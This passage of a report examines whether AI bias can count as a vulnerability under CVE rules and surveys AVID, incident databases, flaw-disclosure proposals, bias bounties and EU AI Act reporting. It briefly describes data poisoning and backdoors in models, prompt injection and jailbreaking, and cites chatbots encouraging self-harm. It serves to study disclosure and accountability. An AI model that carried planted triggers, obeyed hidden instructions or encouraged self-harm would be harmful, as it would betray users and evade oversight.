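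The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, builds on this list. According to an announcement to its users, the NVD takes all its records from the CVE list and leaves decisions about their legitimacy to the CVE Program. A finding that cannot get a CVE identifier therefore cannot enter the NVD. NIST adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. It once aimed to do this for every record, but submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, it has done so only for records that meet its priority criteria, although the database still lists the others.

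An identifier matters because other rules and tools depend on it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that US regulations require federal civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD. Commercial scanning tools also rely on identifiers. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a company's network can look up that version, report CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update. A security team that works through such reports may never hear about a defect that has no identifier.

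### A gender bias finding under the CVE rules

Suppose a researcher gives BERT, the older language model discussed earlier, hundreds of sentences with a missing pronoun. It favours "she" in sentences about nurses and "he" in sentences about engineers. The researcher publishes the result and requests a CVE identifier. (A separate project, the AI Vulnerability Database, has a record of gender bias in BERT.)

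The assigner would have to apply the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

Rule 4.2.3 forbids assigners to decide on the type of technology alone, and it specifically mentions AI and machine learning, so they can't reject the finding just because BERT is an AI model. But the finding still has to meet the same definition of a vulnerability that a defect in a web server does.

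The first part of that definition describes a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data or systems) or availability (keeping a system working for its users). BERT's stereotype reveals no secrets, changes no data and doesn't stop the model from running. Ordinary users also get the skewed answers without anyone attacking the model.

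The second part is broader and covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". But under Rule 4.1.2, assigners should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rule's examples of security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of a target, or another violation of security policy. The document defines the rule's "should not" as "not recommended" rather than prohibited, so an assigner could still make an exception.

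Rule 4.1.13 offers only weak support for treating bias as a vulnerability. Under the rule, "sociotechnical" changes may create new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability. One of its examples is a change in attitudes towards protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted and now regard as insecure. A sympathetic assigner might argue that stereotypes developers once ignored could likewise become vulnerabilities as attitudes change. But unencrypted data was always readable by anyone watching the network, so that example concerns security. The rule's other example, faster computers that make old cryptography insecure, does too.

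The supplier gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. For BERT, that would probably be Google, which created the model. If Google refused or did not reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation would have to decide whether the published finding was a vulnerability and, if so, direct another assigner to issue the identifier. Google therefore has no veto, but the supervising organisation would apply the same definition of a vulnerability. Suppliers can also state in advance what they will cover. OpenAI (2025), which assigns identifiers for its own products, limits its policy to technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, distributed software and data.

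The rules also recommend that assigners consider whether defects are "independently fixable" when deciding how many identifiers to issue. Two bugs normally get separate identifiers if a programmer can fix one without the other. It is hard to say whether BERT's association of nurses with women is separate from its association of engineers with men, since retraining might change both. When assigners are unsure, the rules recommend a single identifier. This test would not rule out the BERT finding, because it concerns how to count vulnerabilities, and rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

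An assigner who followed the rules would almost certainly refuse the request, mainly because of rule 4.1.2. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a wider category of reportable "flaws" and similarly observes that many important bias reports may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. It adds that problems in machine-learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity. A single stereotyped sentence reveals little about BERT, unlike a successful break-in, which can by itself prove that a server has a defect.

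Even if the researcher got an identifier, the record might not help users much. It would have to name a product and a type or cause of vulnerability, but not the size of the skew or the groups compared. Analysts calculate the standard severity score, CVSS, from effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a finding that affects none of them scores zero. A record for BERT would also be a poor guide to products built on it, since the classifiers Jentzsch and Turan built on BERT differed in which sex they favoured.

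### The looser rules of 2020

The researcher would have had a better chance six years earlier, when the CVE Program mostly left assigners to decide what counted as a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) were in force when Spring and colleagues wrote their paper, which quotes the programme's statement that it "does not adhere to a strict definition of a vulnerability".

| Situation | Rules quoted in 2020 | Rules in force since August 2026 |
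|---|---|---|
| The supplier considers the issue a vulnerability | Assigners must accept this | Assigners should accept this |
| The issue violates a product's security policy | Assigners should treat it as a vulnerability | It falls within the definition |
| The issue has some other negative impact | Assigners may treat it as a vulnerability | Assigners should not treat it as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact |

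The 2020 wording on negative impact was circular because it allowed assigners to treat a reported "vulnerability" as a vulnerability. But it did not require the impact to concern security, so an assigner who thought BERT's stereotypes were harmful could have issued an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, version 4.0 (2024), introduced the stricter wording, and the definition and rule 4.1.2 have not changed since.

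Spring and colleagues used the looser rules for a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. The existing system could already handle programming errors in machine-learning software, such as memory errors in Google's TensorFlow library, so they focused on flaws in learning algorithms and trained models. They followed these flaws through six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

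They were concerned that academic researchers knew a great deal about attacks on learning algorithms but had no clear way to reach the people who ran systems built on those algorithms. They concluded that identifiers could help the two groups communicate and introduce researchers to the practical side of security.

The experiment supports assigning identifiers to attacks on models more than to unfair models. Spring and colleagues defined a vulnerability in terms of security policy, considered only vulnerability management, and left wider issues such as general risk management for future work. An identifier for BERT's stereotypes might also help researchers reach users, but the users' security teams might not know how to judge or correct a stereotype.

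### A vendor's case for exclusion

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in a developer blog post, *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, that models should not get CVE identifiers. It divides most proposed identifiers for models into three kinds. Some describe defects in the software that runs a model, which should get their own identifiers. Others describe tampering with data or model files, which organisations should usually handle by checking where the files came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour, including bias and the memorisation of training data, which developers should address when they design an application.

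NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers every query correctly. If a website passes visitors' text to the database unchecked, an attacker can write queries that extract private data. The defect is in the website, because the database is working as designed. By the same reasoning, a model that reproduces a pattern in its training data is doing what its developers trained it to do, and the people who build an application around it are responsible for the consequences.

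NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model needs a CVE identifier. Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it? For nearly all proposed cases, NVIDIA answers no to both. It argues that CVE identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and would stop being useful if they also covered properties common to all machine learning.

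NVIDIA has an interest in this question because it releases AI models and would have to respond to identifiers assigned to them. But it also makes software for running models, where it thinks identifiers do belong, so it would still have to respond to some under its own position.

Another reason to leave bias out is that the CVE system is already under strain. Notes from the programme's July 2026 forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities describe sharp rises in the number of reports, many of them false or duplicated, along with backlogs and burnout among the people who check them (CVE Program, 2026). Bias reports would add to this work and often require statistical and social judgements that security staff are not trained to make.

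### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's argument

The CVE Program has issued identifiers for things that work as designed. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, a mathematical procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Researchers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so an attacker could substitute one for the other. Programs that used MD5 had this weakness even if they implemented it perfectly. The identifier was still useful as a warning to organisations to stop relying on MD5. An identifier for a biased model could similarly serve as a warning to employers to choose another one.

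The size and even the direction of a bias can be specific to one model, so bias is not always a general property of machine learning. In a hiring test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, while most later models favoured Black names. Some biases also have a clear cause and a known fix. The health-care algorithm was biased because it predicted cost, and a new label removed most of the bias. This was a discrete, fixable defect in a particular product, but it would probably still not qualify for a CVE entry because it had no security impact. The restriction to security therefore explains the exclusion of bias better than the claim that bias is diffuse or impossible to fix.

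Supporters of a wider reading can point to the phrase "implicit security policy". If an employer's policy is that an applicant's sex must not affect a hiring program's ranking, a model that lets it do so allows a violation of that policy. The word "security" weakens this argument, because almost any disappointing output would qualify if every company policy counted. But the rules leave violations of explicit or implicit security policy to the assigner's judgement, so they do not settle every case.

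Some biases could meet even a narrow reading. A phone's face unlock, for example, might produce more false matches for some demographic groups, as many face recognition algorithms have in NIST's tests. A stranger would then have a better chance of unlocking a phone that belonged to someone in one of those groups. That would give an attacker more access, which rule 4.1.2 lists as an example of a security impact. The phone maker could reply that no face recognition is perfect, but an assigner would still have good reason to consider the flaw a vulnerability.

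The rules also leave two ways for bias to gain wider recognition. First, rule 4.1.1 says other assigners should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability, so Google could support an identifier for BERT even though rule 4.1.2 suggests BERT should not get one. Second, assigners who cannot reach a clear decision should issue an identifier so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus forms around such an issue, the programme must consider changing its rules, but it does not have to change them. Most companies also have little reason to volunteer their own models as a test.

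### Planted and inherited bias

NVIDIA makes one exception for models. If an attacker puts malicious examples into the training data, the resulting model may deserve an identifier. NVIDIA's examples include an image classifier that gives wrong labels when it sees a hidden trigger, and a language model biased by poisoned prompts. CVE rule 4.1.8 similarly lets assigners treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor.

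As a result, the same skew may qualify for an identifier if someone planted it but not if the model inherited it. Suppose two copies of BERT both give "he" an 80% probability in sentences about engineers. One learned this from ordinary books and web pages, and the other learned it because an attacker added thousands of invented sentences about male engineers to the training text. Only the second could plausibly qualify, although an employer who used either copy to sort résumés might reject the same women.

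There are good reasons to treat data poisoning and inherited bias differently. In a poisoning attack, someone makes an unauthorised change to the data, which is a breach of integrity in the ordinary security sense. Users may be able to return to a clean version of the model, and they have reason to suspect that the attacker planted other behaviour. With inherited bias, there may be no earlier clean version.

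However, NVIDIA's preference for discrete weaknesses does not separate poisoned models from models with inherited bias. NVIDIA accepts a poisoned model partly because the bad behaviour is reproducible and belongs to a specific file, but an inherited stereotype can meet both conditions. The difference is that an attacker caused the poisoning. An outside researcher often cannot tell whether there was an attacker, because the training data is secret and the outputs may look alike. Whether a report qualifies can therefore depend on facts that only the developer can check. Some cases would be hard to classify even with the data, such as propaganda that someone published to influence readers and a developer later collected for training.

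### The CVE AI working group

The CVE Program has been trying to define its position on AI since at least 2024. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August describe a working group considering whether poor-quality output from an AI product should count as a vulnerability. The group was also considering products used outside the field they were trained for, such as a medical model applied to business problems. Both questions are relevant to bias, since a model may give worse results for some groups of people, or for people unlike those in its training data.

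By December, the group had about 30 members and had prepared a survey on what in AI should qualify for an identifier. According to the CVE Program's notes for that month, a board member warned that outside organisations might shape the scope of CVE identifiers for AI if the programme did not set clear limits soon. In January 2025, the group was still drafting a statement of the programme's position, according to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

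On 1 October 2025, the group presented the board with a draft playbook, which the CVE Program's minutes describe as guidance for organisations that release products containing AI. The two main problems it covers are errors in how software loads a model file, which can let an attacker run harmful code, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The minutes do not mention bias. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

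The programme does not appear to have published a final version since. The July 2026 forum dealt with AI as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, and its notes do not mention the playbook or bias in models. Participants did not clearly agree on how far the programme should change. The revisions listed in the August 2026 rules also include nothing about the quality or fairness of a model's outputs.

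The CVE Program has also started a pilot in which frontier AI companies assign identifiers. Under its guidance, they should assess whether an issue is likely to matter in real use, and should not assign an identifier when an affected installation "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". The pilot gives these companies a bigger part in the system but keeps the system focused on security.

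### Counting AI-related records

There are also few AI-related CVE records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used several AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, placing each in one of three categories. The system had an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
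|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain (traditional vulnerabilities in the software and components behind AI products) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks on AI systems themselves) | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records therefore concern fairly traditional software defects. Maugeri found that disclosures of adversarial problems had increased since 2024, but some kinds of attack still had few records. Maugeri recommends more research on those attacks and more detailed reports.

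None of the three categories describes inherited bias. If a record about BERT's stereotypes existed, the system would have to class it as an attack, even though there was no attacker, as a supply-chain defect, or as unrelated to AI. The count therefore cannot show how many records, if any, concern inherited bias. It is an even worse measure of how common biased models are, because the CVE rules would keep most reports about them off the list.

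## Databases and reporting schemes that try to record bias

Several projects outside the CVE system accept findings about bias. Some store test results, and others collect news stories. Some proposals would also have companies take reports directly from outsiders.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, borrowed the format of the CVE list but covered much more. Its original classification covers security, ethics and performance, so a biased model can be listed even if no one has attacked it. According to the OECD's catalogue page, *AI Vulnerability Database*, AVID was also meant to store measurements of each harm and known ways to reduce it. A second set of labels, described in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, places each issue at one of six stages of development, from understanding the business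 problem to deployment.

AVID (2022) filled in its record of gender bias in BERT, number AVID-2022-V001, as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Gender bias in sentence completion by bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT |
| Details | The bias perpetuates negative social and professional stereotypes of women |
| Reports | R0001 (a test with the HONEST metric) and R0003 (a test of job stereotypes with the WinoBias dataset) |
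| Risk domain | Ethics |
| Subcategory | E0101, group fairness |
| Lifecycle stage | L05, evaluation |
| Developer | Blank |
| Deployer | Hugging Face |
| Artifact | The model bert-base-uncased |
| Class | Evaluation of a language model |
| Credits | Harry Saini (AVID) and Sasha Luccioni (Hugging Face) |
| Published and last modified | 23 December 2022 |
| Version | 0.1 |

AVID's documentation distinguishes a "vulnerability", a general way a system fails, from a "report", one piece of evidence for that failure. It uses the BERT record as its example, although it numbers the second report R0002. This structure suits bias better than a CVE record does, because researchers can attach several measurements to one bias. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence with something hurtful, while WinoBias tests whether it matches pronouns to jobs by stereotype. A model could do well on one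 test and badly on the other.

The record is less useful to someone deciding whether to use a product. It doesn't give the size of the bias, which is in the two reports, and it names no products built on BERT. The developer field is blank, although Google created the model, and the record lists the deployer as the website that hosts a copy. "Evaluation" presumably refers to the stage at which testers found the bias, since the bias probably came from the training text.

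AVID narrowed its scope when it rebuilt the database in 2026. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, it now covers only general-purpose AI, which includes generative models, assistants such as ChatGPT, and the tools and applications developers build around them. This could still include a résumé screener based on a commercial language model, but it would exclude the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, the COMPAS risk score and most face recognition. Some of the best evidence of bias is about systems like these excluded ones.

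The rebuild added 277 reports. Many are existing CVE records about software for building AI products, and others come from automated red-team tests, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Security companies and other contributors supplied the rest. AVID kept its older records as "legacy" entries, noting that they date from when its scope was broader. For now, it has stopped adding "vulnerabilities" and files every new submission as a report, because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

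Majumdar does not count the bias records before or after the change. Bias is unlikely to be a large part of the additions, given the new sources. CVE records almost never concern it, and red-team tests can reveal prejudiced text but are a poor way to find a gap in selection rates, which requires comparing many decisions.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. This format suits single events, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, better than a model's general tendencies, as two of the database's entries on bias show.

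Incident 12 in the AI Incident Database concerns the gender stereotypes that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word embeddings. Their research paper is the only supporting report. The entry gives 1 January 2016 as both the start and the end of the incident, and leaves open whether anyone was harmed. It also names Microsoft Research and Boston University as the deployers of a system that harmed women and minority groups. Researchers at those institutions had exposed the problem, but the form has no separate field for people who discover problems.

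The AI Incident Database's *Incident 529* covers stereotypes in Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work. Its three supporting reports are a 2022 Gizmodo article, a 2023 Bloomberg investigation and a tweet by one of the Bloomberg reporters. The bias has no date of its own, so the incident is dated 22 August 2022, the day Stable Diffusion was released to the public. The entry doesn't identify anyone who lost a job or a loan. It counts as one incident, the same as a single false arrest, although people have used Stable Diffusion to make a vast number of pictures.

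The AI Incident Database's classification page gives a rough idea of how common discrimination is among its entries. Software has sorted 988 incidents into risk categories, with 219 (22%) under "discrimination and toxicity", which includes hate speech and other toxic content as well as bias. A narrower category, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, has 115 incidents (12%).

Another subcategory covers systems that work less well for some groups, such as face recognition with unequal error rates. It is not listed on the page, which appears to show only the five largest subcategories, the smallest with 84 incidents. The other 104 incidents under the heading must therefore be split between toxic content and unequal performance, with at most 84 in either. That leaves 20 to 84 cases of unequal performance. Adding them to the 115 gives a total of 14% to 20% for bias in the sense used here.

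These counts are undated and cover only part of the database, which had reached incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The category was still among the three most common in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). In that study, most of the language models agreed with experts on the broad category about as often as two experts agreed with each other. But the comparison used only ten incidents, so one different answer would have changed the score by ten percentage points.

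Other researchers have counted different sets of incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers about 320 incidents involving 47 AI companies, taken from the same database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three databases and covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

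| Incidents | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 988 in the AI Incident Database | Discrimination and toxicity | 22% |
| The same 988 | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation only | 12% |
| About 320 used by Piao and colleagues, up to 2024 | Discrimination and toxicity | 26% |
| 1,901 used by Allmendinger and colleagues, 2016 to 2026 | Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society, without economic harm | 11% |

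The last figure is lower partly because it excludes economic harms, which would include many cases of people being refused work or credit. All of these percentages are shares of what people noticed and reported, not estimates of how often AI systems discriminate.

### The OECD monitor and the dependence on news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, count more than 16,600 entries in it as of July 2026, compared with more than 1,500 each in AVID and the AI Incident Database. All three include ethical problems as well as security ones. Bieringer and colleagues leave ethical problems out of their own reporting scheme because they lack an attacker, which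 is also why inherited bias fits so badly into CVE.

The number of entries in the monitor is a poor measure of how much harm it has found. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor takes groups of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to decide which describe incidents. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, and general stories about a trend can also be included. When the researchers searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in the United States, they found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. Only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

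People choose what enters the AI Incident Database, which reduces duplication but makes the database depend on what its contributors read. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some run searches. The database also accepts research papers and court filings, as Incident 12 shows, but most of the material is news articles.

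The number of recorded bias cases can therefore change when journalists' interests change. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that US outlets' coverage of discrimination and toxicity risks varied with their political leaning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two ways the AI Incident Database can mislead over time. Greater public interest in AI brings in more reports even if the systems are no worse, and failures are underreported once they become familiar. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, a tenth news story about a biased hiring tool is less likely to appear than the first, even if the tool has rejected more people by then.

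Companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. In 82 discrimination cases, the company had not mentioned that kind of risk in its filings beforehand, and in only one of these had it done so by its next regular filing. Companies have mentioned bias more often since 2024, but frequently in a general sentence about harmful content or inaccuracy. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about risks to the business, so they may never have to disclose a bias that costs them nothing.

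### Why biased decisions rarely become incidents

Suppose a hiring model selects 60% of men and 40% of women, as in the earlier example. A woman it rejects learns her own result but not how it scored similar men. Since the model also rejects 40% of men, her rejection is weak evidence of bias.

A researcher with the results of many applicants could find the pattern, but would need about 97 men and 97 women to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a standard statistical test. If the model selected 51% of men and 49% of women, the researcher would need about 9,800 of each. Gaps of a few percentage points are typical of recent résumé experiments, so a bias of that size could affect thousands of people before anyone could prove it from applicants' results. By contrast, a journalist can report a single self-driving car crash.

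Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining cases got through each of the six filters, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database.

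They describe a case likely to go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone describes the pattern. They think bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of being included. *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, has generated news coverage and public filings.

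Even a complete list of complaints would not be enough to measure bias, because it leaves out the decisions nobody complained about. If 1,000 women and 500 men apply through a hiring tool and one in ten of each group complains, the list will contain twice as many complaints from women, and the tool may seem biased against them. The database would also need the number of applicants in each group and the number selected, which employers rarely publish.

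The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations with harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, all conversations about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful or inadequate responses fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. For most kinds of harm, including most biased decisions, companies publish too little about usage for even a rough estimate.

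### Flaw disclosure

One alternative to waiting for news is to let outsiders report a model's general behaviour, with evidence, to the company that made it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a system modelled on CVE but with a different test of what counts. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The process would work like this:

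1. **The company publishes a model card.** This document states what the model is for (its intent) and lists its limits and known problems (its scope). One of their examples of intent is a promise that an image generator will show people in each career at US demographic rates.
2. **Someone submits a report.** It contains inputs, the outputs they produced and an explanation of how these contradict the card.
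3. **The company reviews it.** The company checks that the examples support the claim and that the claim falls within the card. It can reject the report, including on statistical grounds, or ask for more data.
4. **The reporter can appeal.** An independent panel decides disputed cases and can examine confidential data from the company.
5. **The system keeps the examples.** It runs them again on later versions of the model in case the flaw returns.

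These rules don't require anyone to show that a bias harms security. If a developer promised in an image generator's model card that its images would match US demographic proportions, a finding that it drew almost no female engineers would qualify, and the dispute would be about the evidence for that finding.

That dispute could be difficult. Suppose women hold 15% of the jobs in an occupation and a user submits 20 pictures without a woman in any of them. A generator that matched that share, as promised, would produce such a set only about 4% of the time, which would seem strong evidence against it if the user had tried only that occupation. But if the user had tried 30 occupations with the same share of women and submitted only the worst result, such a generator would produce at least one all-male set about 69% of the time. Running the 20 prompts again would confirm that the generator can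 produce these pictures, but not that they are typical. So Cattell and colleagues want the company to be able to challenge a selective sample and the panel to be able to ask for the company's own data.

The larger weakness is that the company writes the standard by which others judge it. A developer exposes itself to more reports by promising that its model is free of demographic bias than by promising little. The proposal acknowledges this and cites the sparse card for an early Mistral model as an example. The company can also use the scope section to exclude known problems that it cannot or does not intend to fix within a year. A developer could therefore list gender stereotypes as a known limitation and reject every report about them, although the listing would at least warn users.

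A "common use" clause would limit this by adding widespread uses to the card even if the company had not planned for them. If many employers began sorting résumés with a general chatbot, for instance, its maker would have to accept reports about hiring bias. The proposal doesn't specify how widespread a use must be to count as common, and someone would have to measure usage that only the company can see. The proposal also lacks an agreed standard for model cards. The panel could use its access to confidential data to help settle disputes, but the public would have to trust its decision without seeing the evidence.

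A 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addresses some of the practical obstacles. Piao and colleagues cite it among calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. The relay would matter for inherited bias because one model may be used in many products. A finding about BERT could then reach both Google and the companies that built classifiers on the model.

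### Bias bounties and company policies

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. Twitter ran an early bounty for bias in 2021, after users complained that its automatic cropping of photographs favoured white faces. The company released the cropping model's code and offered prizes of up to $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces to raise the model's estimate of how much they would draw a viewer's eye. The changes tended to make the faces slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned.

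Unlike a rejected job applicant, the contestants could run the model as often as they liked and test one change at a time. But Twitter chose which model to release, and it had already cut back on automatic cropping. A bounty on a model that a company still relied on, or sold to employers, would be a harder test of the company's willingness to hear bad news.

Few companies routinely invite reports of bias. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, chosen from lists by the market analyst Gartner, with data up to August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, 40% offered rewards for reports, 16% accepted reports without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, and their policies treated some common problems very differently.

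| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in text (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Bias has no category of its own. The nearest is harmful output, which the researchers matched to toxic content or false information in the MIT scheme rather than to unfair discrimination. It is therefore unclear whether harmful output covers some of the most important cases of bias. For example, a hiring program might give a woman 62 points and an equally qualified man 66. Neither score is toxic or obviously false, so a company that accepts reports of harmful output might still reject a report about them.

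The travel company Skyscanner, however, gives testers a sample query for finding bias, and in 2024 some policies added rewards for specific issues such as bias. A company might also accept reports about problems its policy doesn't mention. Still, only 5% of the 264 companies explicitly accepted reports about content safety, which includes discrimination, toxicity and misinformation. Those problems made up 41% of the incidents in the comparison.

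Companies that exclude such reports often say that the behaviour has no security impact, can't be reproduced reliably or can't be fixed directly. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through a separate channel and share data with outside researchers, though they do not argue that bounties must cover them. The shared data would also help with the missing counts of decisions if it included ordinary uses as well as complaints.

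### Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

Mandatory reporting would depend less on news coverage or goodwill. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, to tell national authorities about serious incidents. The Act counts a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

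According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the analysis.

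These deadlines suit sudden failures better than inherited bias. They run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never compares results between groups may never become aware of one. It may also lack the data to do so, since employers, not software makers, often hold the records of who applied and who was hired. The Act's separate duties to examine training data for bias could reveal more cases, but those duties have been postponed.

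For stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software, the postponement lasts until 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the technical requirements, so it is less clear whether it applies before then, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Regular reports about biased hiring software are therefore unlikely before the end of 2027. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a standard reporting form in autumn 2025, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes.

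A separate rule, Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It does not cover companies that use those models, so an employer whose chatbot turned down older applicants would have no duty under it. Laws in California and New York are narrower still, applying to a handful of leading developers and covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but not ordinary discrimination.

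The EU reports would not automatically improve the public record either. They go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. A regulator could learn that several employers had reported the same biased product while applicants, researchers and other buyers knew nothing about it. Publishing even a summary, with the product's name, the groups compared and the number of decisions examined, would give outsiders details that news-based databases usually lack.
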